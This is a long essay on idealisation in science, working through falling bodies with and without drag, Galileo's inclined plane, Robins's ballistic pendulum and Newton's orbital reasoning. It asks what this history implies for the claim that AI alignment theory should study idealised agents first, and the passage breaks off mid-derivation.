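# Ideal-case reasoning in science and engineering: when solving the simplified problem first has worked, and what that implies for AI alignment theory

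## What an idealised model is, and three ways it can come first

An idealised model is a description of a system that its maker knows is false in some respect but uses because a truer description would be too hard to work with. Physics courses usually begin with a model of bodies falling without air. Suppose a solid steel ball of about 260 g and a table-tennis ball of 2.7 g, each 40 mm across, are dropped from 20 m. Without air, the time to the ground is √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Mass does not appear in the formula, so both balls take 2.02 seconds.

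The calculation so far leaves out drag, the force with which air or another fluid resists a body moving through it. For a ball at these speeds, drag is roughly ½ρCAv², where ρ is the density of the air (1.2 kg per cubic metre), C is a coefficient that depends on shape (about 0.5 for a ball), A is the ball's cross-sectional area and v is its speed. The two balls are the same size, so they meet the same drag at the same speed. At 8.4 m/s, drag equals the weight of the table-tennis ball, which can then fall no faster, but is only about one per cent of the weight of the steel ball. With drag included, the steel ball takes about 2.03 seconds to fall and the table-tennis ball about 3.0. Ignoring drag therefore makes the calculated time half a per cent too short for the steel ball and a third too short for the table-tennis ball.

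Whether air resistance can be ignored depends on the object, the distance it falls and how exact the answer needs to be. If the table-tennis ball falls 20 cm instead of 20 m, the airless formula is again accurate to about half a per cent, because the ball never gets fast enough for drag to matter.

Philosophers of science have a vocabulary for this. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. "There is no air" qualifies, since there is air. Abstraction is leaving a feature out without asserting anything false about it: the calculation above never mentions the colour of the balls, but it does not claim that they have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a planetary model that tracks only where each planet is and disregards its other properties.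 That much is abstraction. Once the modeller also treats the planets as perfect spheres, the model is idealised too. (Some philosophers use "abstraction" more loosely, and let it cover the neglect of a cause that matters.)

Approximation is harder to separate from idealisation, because the two can end in the same formula. The philosopher of physics John Norton draws the line by asking what the description is about. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, whereas an idealisation brings in a second system, often imaginary, and reasons about that one instead. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, works through Norton's example, a body of unit mass falling through a medium whose resistance is proportional to speed (a simpler law than the one for the balls). If μ is the small coefficient of resistance, the speed obeys dv/dt = g − μv. Starting from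 rest, the solution is

v = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)) = gt − gμt²/2 + gμ²t³/6 − …

Keeping only the first term of the series for a falling body's speed gives v ≈ gt. This is an approximation about the real body in the real medium, and the discarded terms give the size of the error. An idealisation instead describes an imaginary body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt exactly, so we need a further reason to think that this body resembles the real one. The usual reason is that behaviour changes smoothly as the omitted factor shrinks to zero. This fails in a singular limit, where a system with a very small amount of some factor behaves quite differently from one with none.

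De-idealisation is putting omitted factors back into a model, or otherwise checking whether omitting them does harm. Adding drag to the model of the falling balls was a de-idealisation, and it showed that the simple model was good enough for the steel ball but not for the table-tennis ball.

### Simplify now, correct later

The classic account of the practice is the philosopher Ernan McMullin's 1985 paper "Galilean Idealization", which named it after Galileo. McMullin, as Bakshi quotes him, distinguished two forms. In construct idealisation, the scientist simplifies the model by leaving out some of the real thing's complexity. In causal idealisation, the scientist simplifies the situation itself, in a laboratory or in thought, so that one cause acts alone. On this reading, Galileo's insight was that complicated situations can be understood by studying their causes separately and then combining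 them.

McMullin expected scientists to add the complications back afterwards, and he thought their success in doing so was evidence about the world. His main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr held the nucleus still, as if it were infinitely heavy, and ignored relativity, although the electron moves at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. Luo and Chua (2026) recount in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that Arnold Sommerfeld put relativity back a few years later, and the corrected model predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum. In a passage quoted in Saatsi's *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (2015), McMullin argued that if the original model had merely fitted the data without resembling the atom, there would be no reason for the correction to work as it did. But the example is awkward for him, because physicists gave up the electron's definite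 orbits in the 1920s. Corrections can therefore improve a model's predictions for years while the model is still wrong about something central.

Weisberg accepts Galilean idealisation as one kind and adds two more. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each has its own justification.

Galilean idealisation means simplifying a problem to make it solvable, expecting to correct the simplifications later. The standard example is a pendulum with no friction or air resistance, which a physicist corrects by adding terms for those forces to the equation of motion.

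Minimalist idealisation keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice, 2018) quotes Weisberg's example, the explanation of Boyle's law, which is the rule that a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure when its volume halves. Theorists often assume that the molecules never collide with each other. The molecules do collide, but in a low-pressure gas the collisions make no difference to the law. Theorists use the false assumption to point that out, and they don't plan to add the collisions back later.

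Multiple-models idealisation is the use of several models of one system, each with its own distortions and none meant to replace the others. Weather forecasters who run several atmospheric models side by side are the obvious example, but Walmsley (2018) argues in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* that Weisberg's category misdescribes ensemble modelling, the practice of drawing conclusions from many model runs together.

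The classification matters for anyone who defends a simplified theory as a step towards a practical one, because only Galilean idealisation comes with the expectation that the simplifications will later be removed. A minimalist model may explain its phenomenon very well without ever becoming something an engineer can use.

### Models that are false throughout

The falling ball is an easy case because it has one false assumption and one corresponding missing term. Rice argues that many respectable models are nothing like this. One of his examples is the lattice gas, a model of fluids in which point particles move in one of six directions between neighbouring nodes on a hexagonal grid. When the momentum of the particles arriving at a node sums to zero, they collide and turn through 60 degrees. Physicists who apply this rule many times to many particles recover much of the large-scale behaviour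 of real fluids. But the model has no single false assumption to correct first, because real fluids are not made of points and their molecules do not move on a grid.

His biological example concerns eiders, sea ducks that winter in the Arctic and dive for mussels. They dive most at the beginning and end of each foraging period, when currents are strong and diving is least profitable. Heath and colleagues (2010) tried to explain this with a model that divided a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps. At each step a bird could rest on the water, dive, or haul out on the ice, and the researchers calculated which schedule would yield the most net energy. Versions that included only the time available, or only the profitability of diving, fitted the observations worse than one that combined profitability, digestion and the tides.

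The model did well, but Rice points out that the step from "this schedule is best" to "evolution produced this schedule" typically relies on an infinite population, offspring that perfectly resemble their parents and selection pressures that never change. The biologist needs these assumptions to use the laws of large numbers and calculate an exact equilibrium, but they also distort natural selection, the process that is supposed to explain the schedule. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice 2019) extends this objection to the general habit of dividing a model into an accurate part that accounts for its success and an inaccurate part that does no harm.

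Rice still defends such models by appealing to universality, the fact that systems with very different parts can show the same large-scale patterns. Physicists can therefore learn about water from a grid of points that doesn't resemble water in detail. But his argument implies that scientists have no general assurance that they can remove a model's false parts one at a time when they need to.

### Checking an idealisation without reversing it

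Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) raise another objection in *Deidealization*. Scientists more often begin with something simple and build on it than start with the full situation and strip it down, so there is usually no full description to go back to by "reversing" the idealisation.

Luo and Chua agree with that but deny that it settles the matter. If justification required a complete description of the target, no model in physics would be justified. They require only a reason to think that the idealised model is close enough, in the respects that matter for the purpose, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealised. For instance, the drag calculation for the two balls ignores buoyancy, which offsets about 1.5 per cent of the table-tennis ball's weight, but it is still good enough to show that the answer that ignores air is badly wrong.

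They describe three kinds of procedure, one of which comes in two forms. The strictest is intra-model de-idealisation, which stays within one family of equations and varies a parameter. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas (R is a constant), and it assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. The van der Waals equation restores both factors:

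(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a measures the attraction between molecules and b the room they take up. When both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal law. By comparing the two laws, a chemist can also see that the ideal law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature. The falling balls fit this pattern, with the ratio of drag to weight as the parameter.

Some idealisations have no parameter to vary. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime grows without limit. For a long time physicists suspected that the symmetry was producing the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved theorems that predicted singularities without assuming the symmetry. Their theorems defined a singularity differently, as a path through spacetime that ends and cannot be continued, and assumed the existence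 of "closed trapped surfaces", from which even outward-going light is drawn inward. Demetrios Christodoulou later proved that such surfaces can form under generic conditions. Luo and Chua call this inter-model de-idealisation within a domain, in which a feature more or less survives as theorists move to quite different and less restrictive models.

Inter-model de-idealisation can also cross domains, by analogy. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only by treating spacetime as if it were perfectly flat at infinity. Gomes and Rovelli (2024) reply that radio waves are similar. An antenna has to be far from the source before the wave separates cleanly from the rest of the field, and the error shrinks with distance in the same way, yet nobody doubts that radio waves carry energy. The strength of this argument depends on whether the two cases are alike physically as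 well as mathematically, and Luo and Chua leave room for doubt about that.

Measurement de-idealisation compares the model's predictions with observations over a long period to see whether refinements shrink the gap. One good match is weak evidence. Bohr's model correctly predicted the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, to three figures, and for some years refinements brought further successes. Then discrepancies appeared that no refinement would remove, and physicists dropped it. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. When it appeared in 1920, most physicists thought it irrelevant to real magnets, and people who studied it were later told they had the "Ising disease". Its standing rose in the 1960s, when new measurements showed how fluids behave near the critical point, where the difference between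 liquid and gas vanishes. Experiments put one quantity, the exponent δ, at about 4.2, while older theories predicted 3 and the Ising model 5.2. Luo and Chua count this in the model's favour, but its error of 1.0 is only slightly smaller than the older theories' error of 1.2. The better evidence is that later refinements and experiments brought theory and measurement closer together.

Luo and Chua concede that a stricter reader might not call the cross-domain and measurement procedures "de-idealisation". They claim only that these are real ways of justifying a model. They also dispute one of the cases Rice relies on. Rice holds that physicists must assume infinitely many particles to explain phase transitions such as boiling, but Luo and Chua side with philosophers who argue that a large finite number is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreement on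 how to interpret infinite limits of this kind.

Engineers face a simpler version of the problem. According to Laymon (1989), if a theory fits experiment closely enough for some practical purpose, the job is done, and the difficulty starts when the engineer needs to know how well the theory will fit new cases. Someone who had tested only steel balls against the formula that ignores air resistance would have found an error of a hundredth of a second, with no warning that the error would be larger for table tennis balls.

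### Three senses of "first"

The claim that science solves the ideal case first can mean three things. It can be a claim about discovery, that somebody had the ideal result before anyone had a realistic theory or a working device. It can be a claim about explanation, that textbooks start with the ideal result and realistic results make sense as departures from it. Or it can be a claim about research effort, that people, money and time should go to the ideal case before practical work.

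A case can support one of these without the others. Teachers explain falling without air before they explain drag, and that order would be right whichever was studied first. The Ising model came first in time, forty years before the measurements that made its reputation, but for most of those years physicists had little reason to put other work aside for it. The claim about effort is the hardest to support from history, because it depends on what the same people would have achieved working on something else. It is also the claim with practical consequences. Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, cite this history, particularly rocketry, as a reason to do theory on idealised agents before practical design.

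Four questions help to establish which sense of "first" a historical case supports:

1. What was left out? "Complexity" is too vague an answer. It should be possible to name the factor, as with drag, and to say when it is large.
2. What did the ideal result settle? It might be a number, a limit that no device can beat, or only a way of thinking about the problem.
3. How was the gap to practice closed? Theorists may have added the missing terms, experimenters may have measured a correction that nobody could derive, or builders may have worked around the problem by trial and error.
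4. Who did the practical work, and did they have the theory when they did it? Builders who succeeded without the ideal result, or before it existed, are evidence against the claim about effort, however useful the theory later became for explaining what they had built.

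## Galileo's motion without resistance, and what happened when gunners used it

Galileo worked out how bodies fall in a vacuum before anyone could make a vacuum large enough to drop things in. His argument appears in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue in which Salviati speaks for Galileo, Sagredo is an intelligent layman and Simplicio defends Aristotle. They take Aristotle to have held that a body ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Salviati claims that in a vacuum everything would fall equally fast, and Simplicio answers that he will never believe this of a lock of wool and a bit of lead.

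Salviati admits that he cannot show directly that all bodies would fall at the same speed in a vacuum, so he compares media of decreasing density. In quicksilver, gold sinks and lead floats. In water, a marble egg sinks a hundred times faster than a hen's egg, yet if both fall 20 cubits (about 12 m) through air, they finish less than four finger-breadths apart. The difference in speed shrinks as the medium gets thinner, and Salviati thinks it "highly probable" that in a vacuum there would be none. This assumes that the behavior doesn't change abruptly at zero density.

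He also has a better argument, based on how the gap between a heavy body and a very light one grows as they fall. By his figures, the light body trails by less than a tenth of the distance after one cubit, by a third after twelve and by nine-tenths after a hundred. The weights don't change during the fall, so if they set the speeds, the ratio between the two distances would stay the same. The ratio does change, so the cause must be something that grows during the fall, and air resistance grows with speed. Salviati adds that this resistance must eventually balance the weight, after which the body falls at a constant speed.

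### Timing a ball on a slope

That left the question of how the speed of a falling body increases. Galileo guessed that it increases in the simplest way, by equal amounts in equal times. (Salviati reports that Galileo had earlier believed speed grows in proportion to the distance fallen.) Under this rule, a body that starts from rest with acceleration a has speed v = at after time t. Its average speed over that time is half of that, so it covers a distance of ½at². In twice the time it falls four times as far, and in successive equal intervals it covers distances in the ratio 1:3:5:7.

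In *Two New Sciences*, Simplicio accepts the proof and asks whether real bodies fall like this. A ball falls 7 m in 1.2 seconds, too fast for Galileo to time, so he slowed the motion down with a slope. Salviati says Galileo took a wooden beam about 12 cubits (7 m) long and cut a straight channel a little over a finger wide along its edge, which he polished and lined with smooth parchment. He raised one end by one or two cubits, a slope of between 5 and 10 degrees, and rolled a hard, very round bronze ball down the channel.

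Galileo used a large vessel of water with a narrow pipe in the bottom as a clock. He let a thin jet run into a glass while the ball rolled, then weighed the water. The vessel lost so little water in a few seconds that the jet stayed nearly steady, so the weight was proportional to the time. According to Salviati, two timings of the same run never differed by more than a tenth of a pulse-beat. The ball covered a quarter of the channel in half the time it took to cover all of it, and in a hundred trials, with other fractions and slopes, the distance always grew as the square of the time.

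On the gentlest of these slopes, the full run lasts about 4.9 seconds. A ball would have to fall 118 m to take that long, and by the end the drag on a bronze ball 4 cm across (Galileo doesn't give the size) would be about a quarter of its weight. At the foot of the slope, the drag on the same ball is about one per cent of the force pulling it down the slope. So the slope made the run long enough for Galileo to time while keeping drag small.

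The ball departed from the ideal in another way, because it rolled. Suppose a solid ball of mass m and radius r rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ. Gravity pulls it along the slope with a force mg sin θ, and friction F at the surface holds it back and makes it spin. The forward motion obeys

ma = mg sin θ − F

and the spin obeys Fr = (2/5)mr² × (a/r), where (2/5)mr² is the moment of inertia of a solid ball. The second equation gives F = (2/5)ma, and putting that into the first gives

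a = (5/7) g sin θ

A rolling ball therefore accelerates at only 5/7 of the rate of one that slides without friction. This 29 per cent error is far larger than the error from air resistance. If the ball rested on the edges of the channel instead of its floor, it turned on a smaller radius and the fraction was smaller still. But the fraction stayed the same all the way down the slope, and a constant multiplier cancels when one compares two distances or two times. Galileo reported only ratios, so his results still followed the square law.

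The same error would have undermined other uses of the experiment. Anyone who calculated the acceleration of free fall from the slope, without knowing about spin, would have got 7.0 m/s² instead of 9.8. Salviati also asks his friends to grant that a ball reaches the same speed down every slope of the same height, including a vertical drop. A rolling ball arrives about 15 per cent slower than a falling one, because some of its energy goes into spinning. The fraction is also constant only while the ball rolls. On a steep enough slope the ball begins to slip, and the fraction climbs towards 1.

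In the middle of the twentieth century the historian Alexandre Koyré doubted that Galileo had done the experiment as described. He thought that Galileo had reached his results mainly by reasoning, and that a vessel of water with a hole in it was a hopeless way to time a rolling ball. In 1961 Thomas Settle, then a graduate student, tried the experiment. *Reconstructing the Experiment* recounts that he set it up in the living room he shared with other students and kept the equipment and procedure as close as he could to Galileo's text. He easily reached the precision Galileo had claimed, a tenth of a pulse-beat, which is a little under a tenth of a second, or about two per cent of the time of the longest run.

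*The Exquisite Experimentalist* (Italian Journal) credits Settle with debunking the myth that the experiment was imaginary, but Settle showed only that Galileo could have done it. The evidence that he did comes more from the historian Stillman Drake, who went through Galileo's unpublished working papers in the 1970s and argued that some of them record measurements of moving balls. If Drake is right, measurement may have guided the theory from early on, although the book presents the definitions and proofs first and the experiment only when Simplicio asks for it.

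### The parabola, and Galileo's own exception

Galileo applied the law to projectiles by treating a shot as two motions at once, a steady one sideways and an accelerated one downwards. In modern notation, a projectile that leaves the ground at speed v and angle α has after time t moved sideways by x = vt cos α and risen to y = vt sin α − ½gt². Eliminating t gives

y = x tan α − gx² / (2v² cos² α)

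which is a parabola. The projectile is back at ground level when y = 0, and its range is then

R = v² sin 2α / g

The range is greatest at 45 degrees, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

In the last part of *Two New Sciences*, Sagredo and Simplicio raise most of the objections a modern reader would. They point out that the ground is not flat, that vertical lines are not parallel, and that the air must slow the horizontal motion and make falling bodies depart from the law of fall. Salviati concedes all of this. He says the Earth's curvature hardly matters, since no gun shoots further than four miles and the centre of the Earth is some four thousand miles away. Air matters more, and he thinks its effects vary too much with a body's shape, weight and speed to be described exactly. The only scientific course, he says, is to prove the theorems for the case without resistance and then apply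 them "with such limitations as experience will teach." He adds that choosing dense, round projectiles reduces the resistance.

Here Galileo himself states Galilean idealisation, but he had poor evidence that the correction would be small. He claims that if a ball of lead and a ball of oak of equal size fall 150 or 200 cubits, the lead lands ahead by less than a hundredth of the distance. By the drag formula, if the balls were 10 cm across, the oak would be about 20 m behind in a fall of 117 m, which is a sixth of the distance. He also describes two lead balls on long threads, one swinging through more than 80 degrees on each side and the other through 5, and says that their counts still agree after hundreds of swings. But a swing of 80 degrees takes about 14 per cent longer than a small one, so the counts should differ by a whole swing after about ten. Salviati concludes from this supposed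 agreement that air hinders fast motion in no greater proportion than slow motion. Even a sound observation would have tested this only at speeds up to about 8 m/s.

Yet Galileo exempts firearms. He calls the speed of a ball from a musket or cannon "supernatural", because it is greater than the ball could reach by falling through air from any height. He proposes firing a gun straight down at a stone pavement from a hundred cubits or more, then from a cubit or two. If the bullet fired from the greater height is less flattened, the air must have slowed it. "This experiment I have not performed," he admits. He expects the path of such a shot to be flatter at the beginning than at the end, but thinks this matters little in practice because his table of ranges is mainly for mortars, which throw their shot high with a small charge of powder.

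His successors paid more attention to the parabola than to the exception. According to Whewell, the Victorian historian of science, later writers on artillery adopted the parabola "somewhat too obsequiously" and underrated air resistance, as Galileo had. Even the astronomer Edmond Halley thought it reasonable to believe that air has no discernible effect on large metal shot, because metal is so much denser. In the older theory that Galileo displaced, a shot climbed at a slant and finally dropped straight down. Whewell points out that this is closer than a parabola to the real path of a fast shot.

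### How Robins measured the speed of a bullet

Measuring how badly the parabola failed required knowing how fast a shot left the gun, and for a century nobody did. Benjamin Robins, in *New Principles of Gunnery* (1742), explains why the existing methods were useless. Gunners could time the shot over a known distance, but the time was so short that an imperceptible error changed the calculated speed by hundreds of feet per second. They could also measure the range and calculate the speed by assuming a parabolic path, but the result could be less than a tenth of the true speed. Because range in a vacuum is proportional to the square of speed, an error that large means the shot travelled less than a hundredth as far as the parabola predicts.

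Robins, an English mathematician and engineer, made the bullet hit something heavy and measured how far the heavy thing moved. He hung an iron pendulum, faced with a thick block of wood, from a stand made of three poles. A ribbon attached to the bottom of the pendulum ran between two steel edges that gripped it lightly, so that the pendulum drew out a length of ribbon as it swung back. He then fired a lead ball ¾ inch across, weighing a twelfth of a pound, into the middle of the wood. His worked example goes like this:

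1. The pendulum weighs 56 lb 3 oz, but its parts hang at different distances from the axis, so they don't all resist the blow equally. Its centre of gravity is 52 inches from the axis and the ball strikes at 66 inches. By timing 200 small swings (253 seconds), Robins found that the pendulum keeps time with a weight on a thread 62⅔ inches long. From these distances he calculated that it resists the ball like a single mass of 56.2 × 52 × 62⅔ / 66², or about 42 lb, at the point of impact.
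2. The ball stays in the wood. Momentum, mass times velocity, is the same before and after, so mv = (m + M)V, where m and v belong to the ball, M is the 42 lb and V is the speed of the wood just after the blow. Since M is about 504 times m, the ball was moving 505 times as fast as the wood.
3. The pendulum draws out 17¼ inches of ribbon. After an adjustment for where the ribbon is attached, this means that the struck point moved 16 inches, measured straight from one end of its arc to the other. It therefore rose by 16² / (2 × 66), or 1.94 inches.
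4. A body needs a speed of about 3¼ feet per second to rise 1.94 inches.
5. The ball was therefore travelling at 505 × 3¼, or about 1,641 feet per second.

The fourth step is Galileo's law of fall without resistance, which Robins calls "the common theory of falling bodies". He could rely on it because air resistance barely affects a block of wood moving at 3 feet per second. The pendulum converted the bullet's speed, at which the law fails, into this much lower one.

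The second step had to use momentum, because nearly all the ball's energy goes into tearing and heating the wood, and only about one part in 505 is left in the swing. Someone who assumed that the impact conserved kinetic energy would have calculated the ball's speed as about 73 feet per second.

Robins's example contained a small error. The struck point hangs below the 62⅔-inch mark that governs the swing, so it starts slightly faster than a body thrown straight up to the same height. Robins published the correction the following year, and Charles Hutton, who edited the 1805 edition, gives the true speed as 1,669 feet per second. Robins claimed that the method itself could be accurate to one part in five hundred. He advised using beech for the block, because a ball that struck the bare iron burst into splinters. He also advised placing the pendulum at least 16 to 18 feet from the muzzle to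 keep the blast of the powder off it. After bursting several barrels, he recommended lighting the charge from a distance with a slow match.

### What the air did to the shot

At 1,669 feet per second and 45 degrees, the formula for a vacuum gives a range of more than 16 miles for both a musket ball and a 24-pound cannon ball, because it doesn't include weight or size. With drag included, the cannon ball meets a resistance of about 22 times its weight as it leaves the gun, and a step-by-step calculation reduces its range to between two and three miles. Drag slows the musket ball more quickly because a small ball has more surface for its weight, as Galileo himself had pointed out about dust. The drag on Robins's musket ball at that speed is more than a hundred times its weight, and halves its speed in roughly the first 200 yards.

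Robins could detect this directly with the pendulum, because he could set it up at any distance from the gun. If a ball of mass m slows from v₁ to v₂ over a distance d, the average resistance is m(v₁² − v₂²)/2d. A ball like his loses about 200 feet per second in the first 100 feet, and he could measure much smaller differences with his instrument. In *An Account of a Book* (1743), a summary for the Royal Society, Robins wrote that the resistance was "much beyond what it is generally esteemed to be".

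Most writers who allowed for air assumed that resistance grows as the square of the speed. Robins accepted this as nearly true within limits but called it "excessively erroneous" as a general rule. He argued that at high speeds the resistance is about three times what the square law predicts. The modern explanation is that his fastest balls travelled faster than sound, at which point the drag coefficient of a ball roughly doubles. Adding a square-law drag term, the obvious correction to the ideal theory, therefore still gave wrong results at the speeds that mattered most to soldiers.

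Robins also used an idealisation of his own, but he measured its error before he built anything on it. His theory of gunpowder assumed that the whole charge turns to gas before the ball has moved appreciably, whereas common opinion held that powder burns gradually as the ball travels along the barrel. He tested the assumption by loading one, two and then three balls on the same charge. If the powder always pushes in the same way, speed should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the load, from 1,700 feet per second for one ball to 1,200 for two and 980 for three. He measured 1,250 to 1,300 for two balls and 1,050 to 1,110 for three. The excess was never more than an eighth, and he attributed it to flame escaping past the first ball. If the common opinion were right, three balls should have gone much faster than they did, since they spend longer in the barrel and more powder would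 have had time to burn.

Leonhard Euler, the leading mathematician of the day, translated the book into German in 1745 and added a long mathematical commentary. Hutton remarks that Euler could have spared himself many of his criticisms if he had noticed Robins's correction to the pendulum rule. Grace's Guide records that the French Academy of Sciences then asked for a translation too. What Euler brought was the mathematics of a path through air. If drag is proportional to the square of the speed, the sideways speed vₓ and the upward speed v_y obey

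dvₓ/dt = −kvvₓ

dv_y/dt = −g − kvv_y

where v = √(vₓ² + v_y²) and k depends on the ball and the air. The total speed v appears in both equations. Sagredo had noticed that Galileo's proof depends on the sideways and downward motions not disturbing each other, and with this kind of drag they do disturb each other. No simple formula for the range replaces v² sin 2α / g. In a paper of 1753 Euler showed how to calculate the path piece by piece, so that others could draw up tables. He kept the rule that resistance grows as the square of the speed, in spite of Robins's evidence against it, and most mathematicians who wrote on the subject over the next decades did the same.

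### Did any of this help gunners?

Historians disagree about how much ballistic theory changed gunnery. A. Rupert Hall, who studied seventeenth-century ballistics, concluded that the parabola interested mathematicians but had little effect on practice, because guns and powder varied too much from shot to shot for a calculated range to be useful, and gunners mostly fired at short range and learned from experience. Brett Steele argued in the 1990s that Robins and Euler changed the situation. He describes an eighteenth-century revolution in ballistics, in which European states taught the new theory to their artillery officers and used it in decisions about guns and charges. The historian Niall Ferguson goes further and, according to *Benjamin Robins on Ballistics*, uses Robins as an example of how science gave the West its military supremacy.

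The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hall was mostly discussing the parabola and Steele the theory that replaced it. Robins's book contains evidence for both. He found that powder which drives a ball at 1,700 feet per second in dry weather may drive it at only 1,200 or 1,300 in damp weather. By the vacuum formula, that reduces the range to between a half and three-fifths of its dry-weather value. He also warned that two shots from the same damp parcel could differ considerably. A gunner with such powder could not have used even a perfect table of ranges, which supports Hall's position.

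But much of the book's practical advice does not involve the path of the shot. Robins calculated that a 24-pound ball leaves a 10-foot cannon before the gun has recoiled half an inch, so only the first part of a gun platform needs to be very solid. He showed that a ball lodged some way in front of the powder can burst the barrel. He also compared powders by the speeds they gave the ball, and found that the powder English grocers sold was about two-thirds as strong as the government's. Gunners and suppliers could use findings like these regardless of how the air affected the shot. So if Steele is right that the new ballistics helped armies, some of that help probably came from measurement and from the theory of what happens inside the gun. It would not follow that the parabola was a necessary first step. European armies had already been using cannon for about three centuries before Galileo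 published.

Someone relying on the French test for gunpowder could easily have gone on trusting the parabola. Inspectors loaded a standard mortar with three ounces of powder and accepted the batch if it threw a heavy ball at least 55 fathoms, or about 107 m. That takes a speed of only about 32 m/s, at which drag on a heavy metal ball is a few per cent of its weight. An inspector who checked the vacuum formula on that mortar would have found it very nearly right. The check would not have revealed the much greater drag on a musket ball, which leaves the barrel about sixteen times as fast.

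Galileo's analysis of a ball rolling down a slope and the gunner's parabola both ignored air resistance. On the slope, air resistance was about one per cent of the force driving the ball. The loss to spin was large, but it was a constant fraction, so it cancelled out of every ratio. For a ball just leaving a musket, air resistance was more than a hundred times the ball's weight, which the theory did include, and it changed throughout the flight. The formula for range in a vacuum can't show whether air resistance is small enough to ignore. Galileo suspected from the violence of the explosion that gunshots were different, but nobody could say how large the difference was until Robins had measured the speed of a bullet.

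## Newton's orbits: from one planet and a fixed Sun to the real solar system

Isaac Newton explained why the Moon stays up by asking what would happen to a stone thrown sideways from the top of a very high mountain. The passage is in *A Treatise of the System of the World*, a less technical account of his theory that was published the year after he died and is included in the 1846 American edition of *Newton's Principia*. A stone thrown gently soon curves to the ground. Newton imagines throwing it faster and faster, so that it lands 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 miles away, until it misses the Earth and comes back round to the mountain. He treats the Earth as a sphere and assumes that there is no air, or that the air does not resist. People usually call this Newton's cannonball, but the gun comes from a similar passage in the *Principia* itself, in which gunpowder fires a lead ball from a mountain.

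The speed needed for an orbit just above the surface follows from Galileo's law of fall. In a short time t, a stone with speed v travels a distance vt sideways and falls ½gt². Over the same distance, the surface of a sphere of radius R drops away by (vt)²/2R. The stone never gets any closer to the ground if the two are equal:

½gt² = (vt)²/2R, so v = √(gR)

With R = 6,371 km this gives 7.9 km/s, and one trip round the Earth takes 2πR/v, or about 84 minutes. Each second the stone falls 4.9 m and the ground curves away by the same distance. Galileo's parabola closely approximates this motion over distances so short that the ground is nearly flat.

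No gun could have tested this. The cannonball would have to travel about 16 times as fast as the musket ball Robins measured, and at that speed the drag on Robins's ball at sea level would be more than 20,000 times its weight. But Newton wanted to show that an orbit is a kind of falling, not to design anything, and he could check the idea against the Moon, which was already in orbit. A modern fiction about AI alignment does treat the cannonball as a design problem.

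### The Moon test

The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre. If gravity weakens as the square of the distance from that centre, its strength at the Moon should be 1/3600 of its strength at the Earth's surface, or about 0.0027 m/s². The Moon's actual acceleration can be calculated from its orbit, because a body moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². For a distance of 384,400 km and a period of 27.3 days, this also comes to 0.0027 m/s².

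Newton compared the distances bodies fall instead of their accelerations. Under a constant force, a body falls 3,600 times as far in a minute as in a second. An inverse-square force would be 3,600 times weaker at the Moon's distance of about 60 Earth radii, so a minute's fall there should match a second's fall near the ground. He found that both were about 15 Paris feet (4.9 m).

His figure for the fall near the ground relied on a pendulum measurement by the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Huygens's theory of the pendulum assumed uniform gravity acting along parallel lines, as on a flat Earth, which conflicted with Newton's argument that gravity points towards a centre and weakens with height. So Newton worked out a theory of pendulums on a sphere and showed that it approaches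 Huygens's as the sphere grows without limit. He could then calculate the error from using the simpler theory.

With more exact figures, the Moon test is off by one per cent. The Moon's mean distance is 60.3 Earth radii, which gives a predicted acceleration of 0.00269 m/s², while the actual value is 0.00272. The prediction treats the Earth as a fixed point and ignores the Sun. The Moon, with 1/81 of the Earth's mass, pulls the Earth towards it, which adds 1.2 per cent to their relative acceleration. The Sun's pull reduces it by about 0.3 per cent on average. With both effects included, the prediction agrees with observation to about 0.1 per cent. Newton could not have done this calculation accurately, because he worked out the Moon's mass from its pull on the tides, and his estimate of that pull was more than twice the true value.

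### Adding the complications in order

The *Principia* (1687) begins with a single body attracted to a fixed point and adds complications roughly in order. Newton proves that an inverse-square force toward the point makes the body move in an ellipse, parabola or hyperbola with the point at one focus, sweeping out equal areas in equal times, and that only such a force produces this motion. After ten sections he remarks that an immovable centre "hardly exists in the natural world" and lets the bodies attract one another. He solves the problem for two bodies, but for three or more he has an exact solution only for a force that, unlike gravity, grows in proportion to distance. For gravity he offers 22 corollaries that mostly describe, without exact figures, how the Sun disturbs the Moon.

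Before he wrote the book, Newton had written in a draft that the planets "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit", because every planet pulls on the Sun and on every other planet. He thought calculating all these motions at once was probably beyond any human mind.

Newton then turns to bodies with size. Until then, he had treated the Earth as a point for convenience. This is plausible for the Moon, which is far away, but much less so for a falling stone, which has some of the Earth a metre below it and some nearly 13,000 km below. The Moon test compares the Moon with the stone, so Newton needs to justify measuring the stone's distance from the Earth's centre.

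Newton supplied the reason by proving that a uniform sphere attracts anything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at its centre. His proof is geometrical, but a modern one is shorter. Take a thin spherical shell of mass m and radius a, and a point outside it at distance r from the centre. Divide the shell into rings, so that every part of a ring is the same distance s from the point. The ring between s and s + ds has mass m·s·ds/(2ar). Gravitational potential, the energy that gravity gives each unit of mass, is −G times the attracting mass divided by its distance, where G is the gravitational constant. Each ring therefore contributes

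−(G/s) × m·s·ds/(2ar) = −Gm·ds/(2ar)

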